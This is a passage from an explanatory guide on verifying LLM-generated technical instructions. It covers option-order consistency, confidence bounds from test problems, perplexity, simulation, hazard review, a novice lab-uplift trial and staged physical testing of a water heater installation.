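A model can give the same answer in every order and still be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to current models with the options in different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer every time on 80.9% of the questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model, between 19% and 21% of the answers that stayed the same were wrong. These tests reordered the options rather than the demonstrations, but reordering demonstrations has the same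 limitation, because it can't reveal a wrong answer that is the same in every order.

A user who writes many similar instructions can test the whole prompt on problems with known answers. Thirty problems without a failure sound convincing. But if the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in thirty would be (1 − p)³⁰, and this only drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If a prompt passes all thirty test problems, it may still fail on up to about 10% of problems, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 problems without a failure. One failure in the thirty raises the limit to about 15%.

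These limits apply only to problems like those tested, and only if the test problems were chosen without favouring easy ones. Testing on thirty open tanks leaves the failure rate on sealed tanks unknown, just as testing on thirty household cables would leave it unknown for the 12 V pump.

### Perplexity as a warning sign

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text of m tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | everything before it))

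If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Unusually high perplexity is a possible sign of distribution shift, because the problem statement may be unlike the training text or the demonstrations. The statement may also just contain a spelling mistake or a serial number. Calculating perplexity requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

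Perplexity would probably not reveal the danger in the heater instructions. The target problem differs from the demonstrations mainly in the word "sealed", and the dangerous instructions continue the open-tank pattern, so the model assigns them a high probability. Averaging over tokens also hides isolated improbable ones. If a solution has 600 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11. If one decisive token has a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.12.

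Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this dilution in real output using entropy, a related measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In solutions of about 600 tokens, leaving out the answer hardly changed the average entropy, so the average mostly measured fluency. Bahuguna then looked only at the answer token of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically assigned its chosen option hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely option.

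The direction of the signal isn't stable either. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3 8B, more probable answer tokens were associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. But in six of eight models, the average log-probability of a whole solution separated right from wrong answers better on four unfamiliar problem sets than on the set used for fitting. Both studies measured the model's output rather than the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about shift. High perplexity is a reason to reread the problem and look for a closer demonstration, but the other checks are still needed when perplexity is low.

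The table gives a next test for some common symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The result is a thousand times too large or small | Missing unit conversion | Recalculate from the problem statement |
| Samples give different quantities | Missing data or a calculation slip | State the data, then run a program |
| The answer stays the same when the load doubles | The model copied it from a demonstration | Remove that demonstration |
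| All samples agree but break a known limit | The demonstrations share a bad or incomplete rule | Recalculate the demonstrations, then try none |
| A part or rating looks unfamiliar | The model recalled it wrongly or invented it | Look it up in the manufacturer's data |
| The quantities are right but there are no precautions | The solved cases never needed any | Ask for a hazard review |

### Simulation

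A simulator can test how the parts of a design work together, which checking each number separately cannot do. In *Preliminary Experiments using LLMs for Design* (2023), Maxwell, de Kleer and colleagues had ChatGPT 4.0 design systems in Modelica, a language for describing and simulating physical systems. The prompt listed the available components and asked the model to connect them. One task was to design a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow electrical signals through and weakens fast ones. Some of the designs looked like circuits, but their output was always zero. Such a circuit would pass a test that only checks whether fast signals are weakened, so the test must also check that slow signals get through.

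In another task, ChatGPT designed the drive system of a vehicle and left out the brake. Nothing in the design's structure showed the fault. It appeared only in the vehicle's behaviour, because pressing the brake pedal didn't slow the vehicle. The researchers also had ChatGPT attempt each repair of its faulty designs ten times with a description of what was wrong and ten times without. For most repairs the description made no difference, so outside feedback is useful only if the model can act on it. Current agents that run code and read the errors may do much better than the ChatGPT of 2023.

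The filter also shows what a simulation can miss. The researchers' filter had a 1,000 Ω resistor and a 0.1 µF capacitor, whose product of 0.0001 seconds determines which signals pass. A separate program then chose values for ChatGPT's layout by matching the voltages in the simulation. One run produced 0.00969 Ω and 0.01041 F, which have almost the same product. By the usual circuit formula, though, a 1 V source at 1,000 Hz would have to supply about 55 A to this filter, compared with half a milliampere for the original. The test compared only voltages, so it could not detect that no ordinary signal source could drive this design.

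A simulation of the heater would have the same weakness. It would show the water reaching 60 °C on time, and could include heat loss through the walls, but it would show the pressure only if someone had modelled the water's expansion.

### Expert and hazard review

An expert can find a fault that nobody thought to put in the simulation or the prompt. In a hazard review, reviewers go through the steps and ask what happens if someone skips one, does it too early, or uses too much or too little, or if a part fails afterwards. For the heater, asking what happens if the thermostat sticks leads to a separate cut-out that disconnects the element, and asking where the water goes leads to the relief valve. A plumber might also ask whether the valve's outlet pipe runs through an unheated loft, where ice could block it.

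The review doesn't depend on the user asking the right question, which was the weakness in the fusion generator story. But reviewers can overlook faults outside their own trade and experience. An electrician, for example, may approve the element and the cable without considering the pressure. The reviewer should have the problem statement and the site details as well as the instructions, because the instructions alone don't show that the tank in the demonstrations was open.

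### Why instructions can fail at the bench

Instructions can pass every check on paper and still fail when someone follows them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 77 could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The main measure was completion of a set sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

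The trial had so few successes that it leaves a wide range of possible effects. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. The result is therefore weak evidence of a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, not evidence of no benefit.

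Hong and colleagues suggest why good benchmark scores did not lead to more completed work. Experts write benchmark questions, and they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up, but a novice may not know that anything is wrong. People with language models sent in their first orders sooner, but the models often recommended the wrong materials, so those orders were right about as often as the other group's. Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture to one.

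These reasons probably apply to plumbing as well as laboratory biology, though the two fields are very different. "Seal the thread and tighten the element" is a correct instruction, but it leaves out how much sealant to use and how far to tighten. A plumber fills in these details from experience, and so does an expert reviewer, who may not notice that they're missing.

### A staged physical test

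Only a physical test can show that the parts fit, that the joints hold and that the intended user understands the steps. It comes last because it costs the most and can hurt someone. It should begin with as little energy as possible. With the corrected heater, the installer can fill the tank with cold water with the power off, look for leaks, and confirm that the relief valve opens by hand. The test should not involve heat until a qualified person has approved the valve and the wiring.

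The installer can then heat the water to 30 °C and compare the time taken with the predicted time. At 6 kW, warming 200 litres by 15 K takes 200 × 4.19 × 15 / 6 = 2,095 seconds, or 35 minutes. At 5.5 kW, which the element would produce on a 230 V supply, it takes 38 minutes. If the water takes an hour, the installer should find out why before heating it to 60 °C. Stopping is easier if someone has written down beforehand which leak, delay or pressure reading will end the test.

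A staged test misses slow faults, such as corrosion, and rare ones, such as a thermostat that sticks in its third year. A single success is also weak evidence about the next installation. By the same calculation as for the thirty test problems, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The test is more informative if the tester has the intended user's skills and didn't write the prompt, because the prompt's author will fill gaps in the instructions without noticing.
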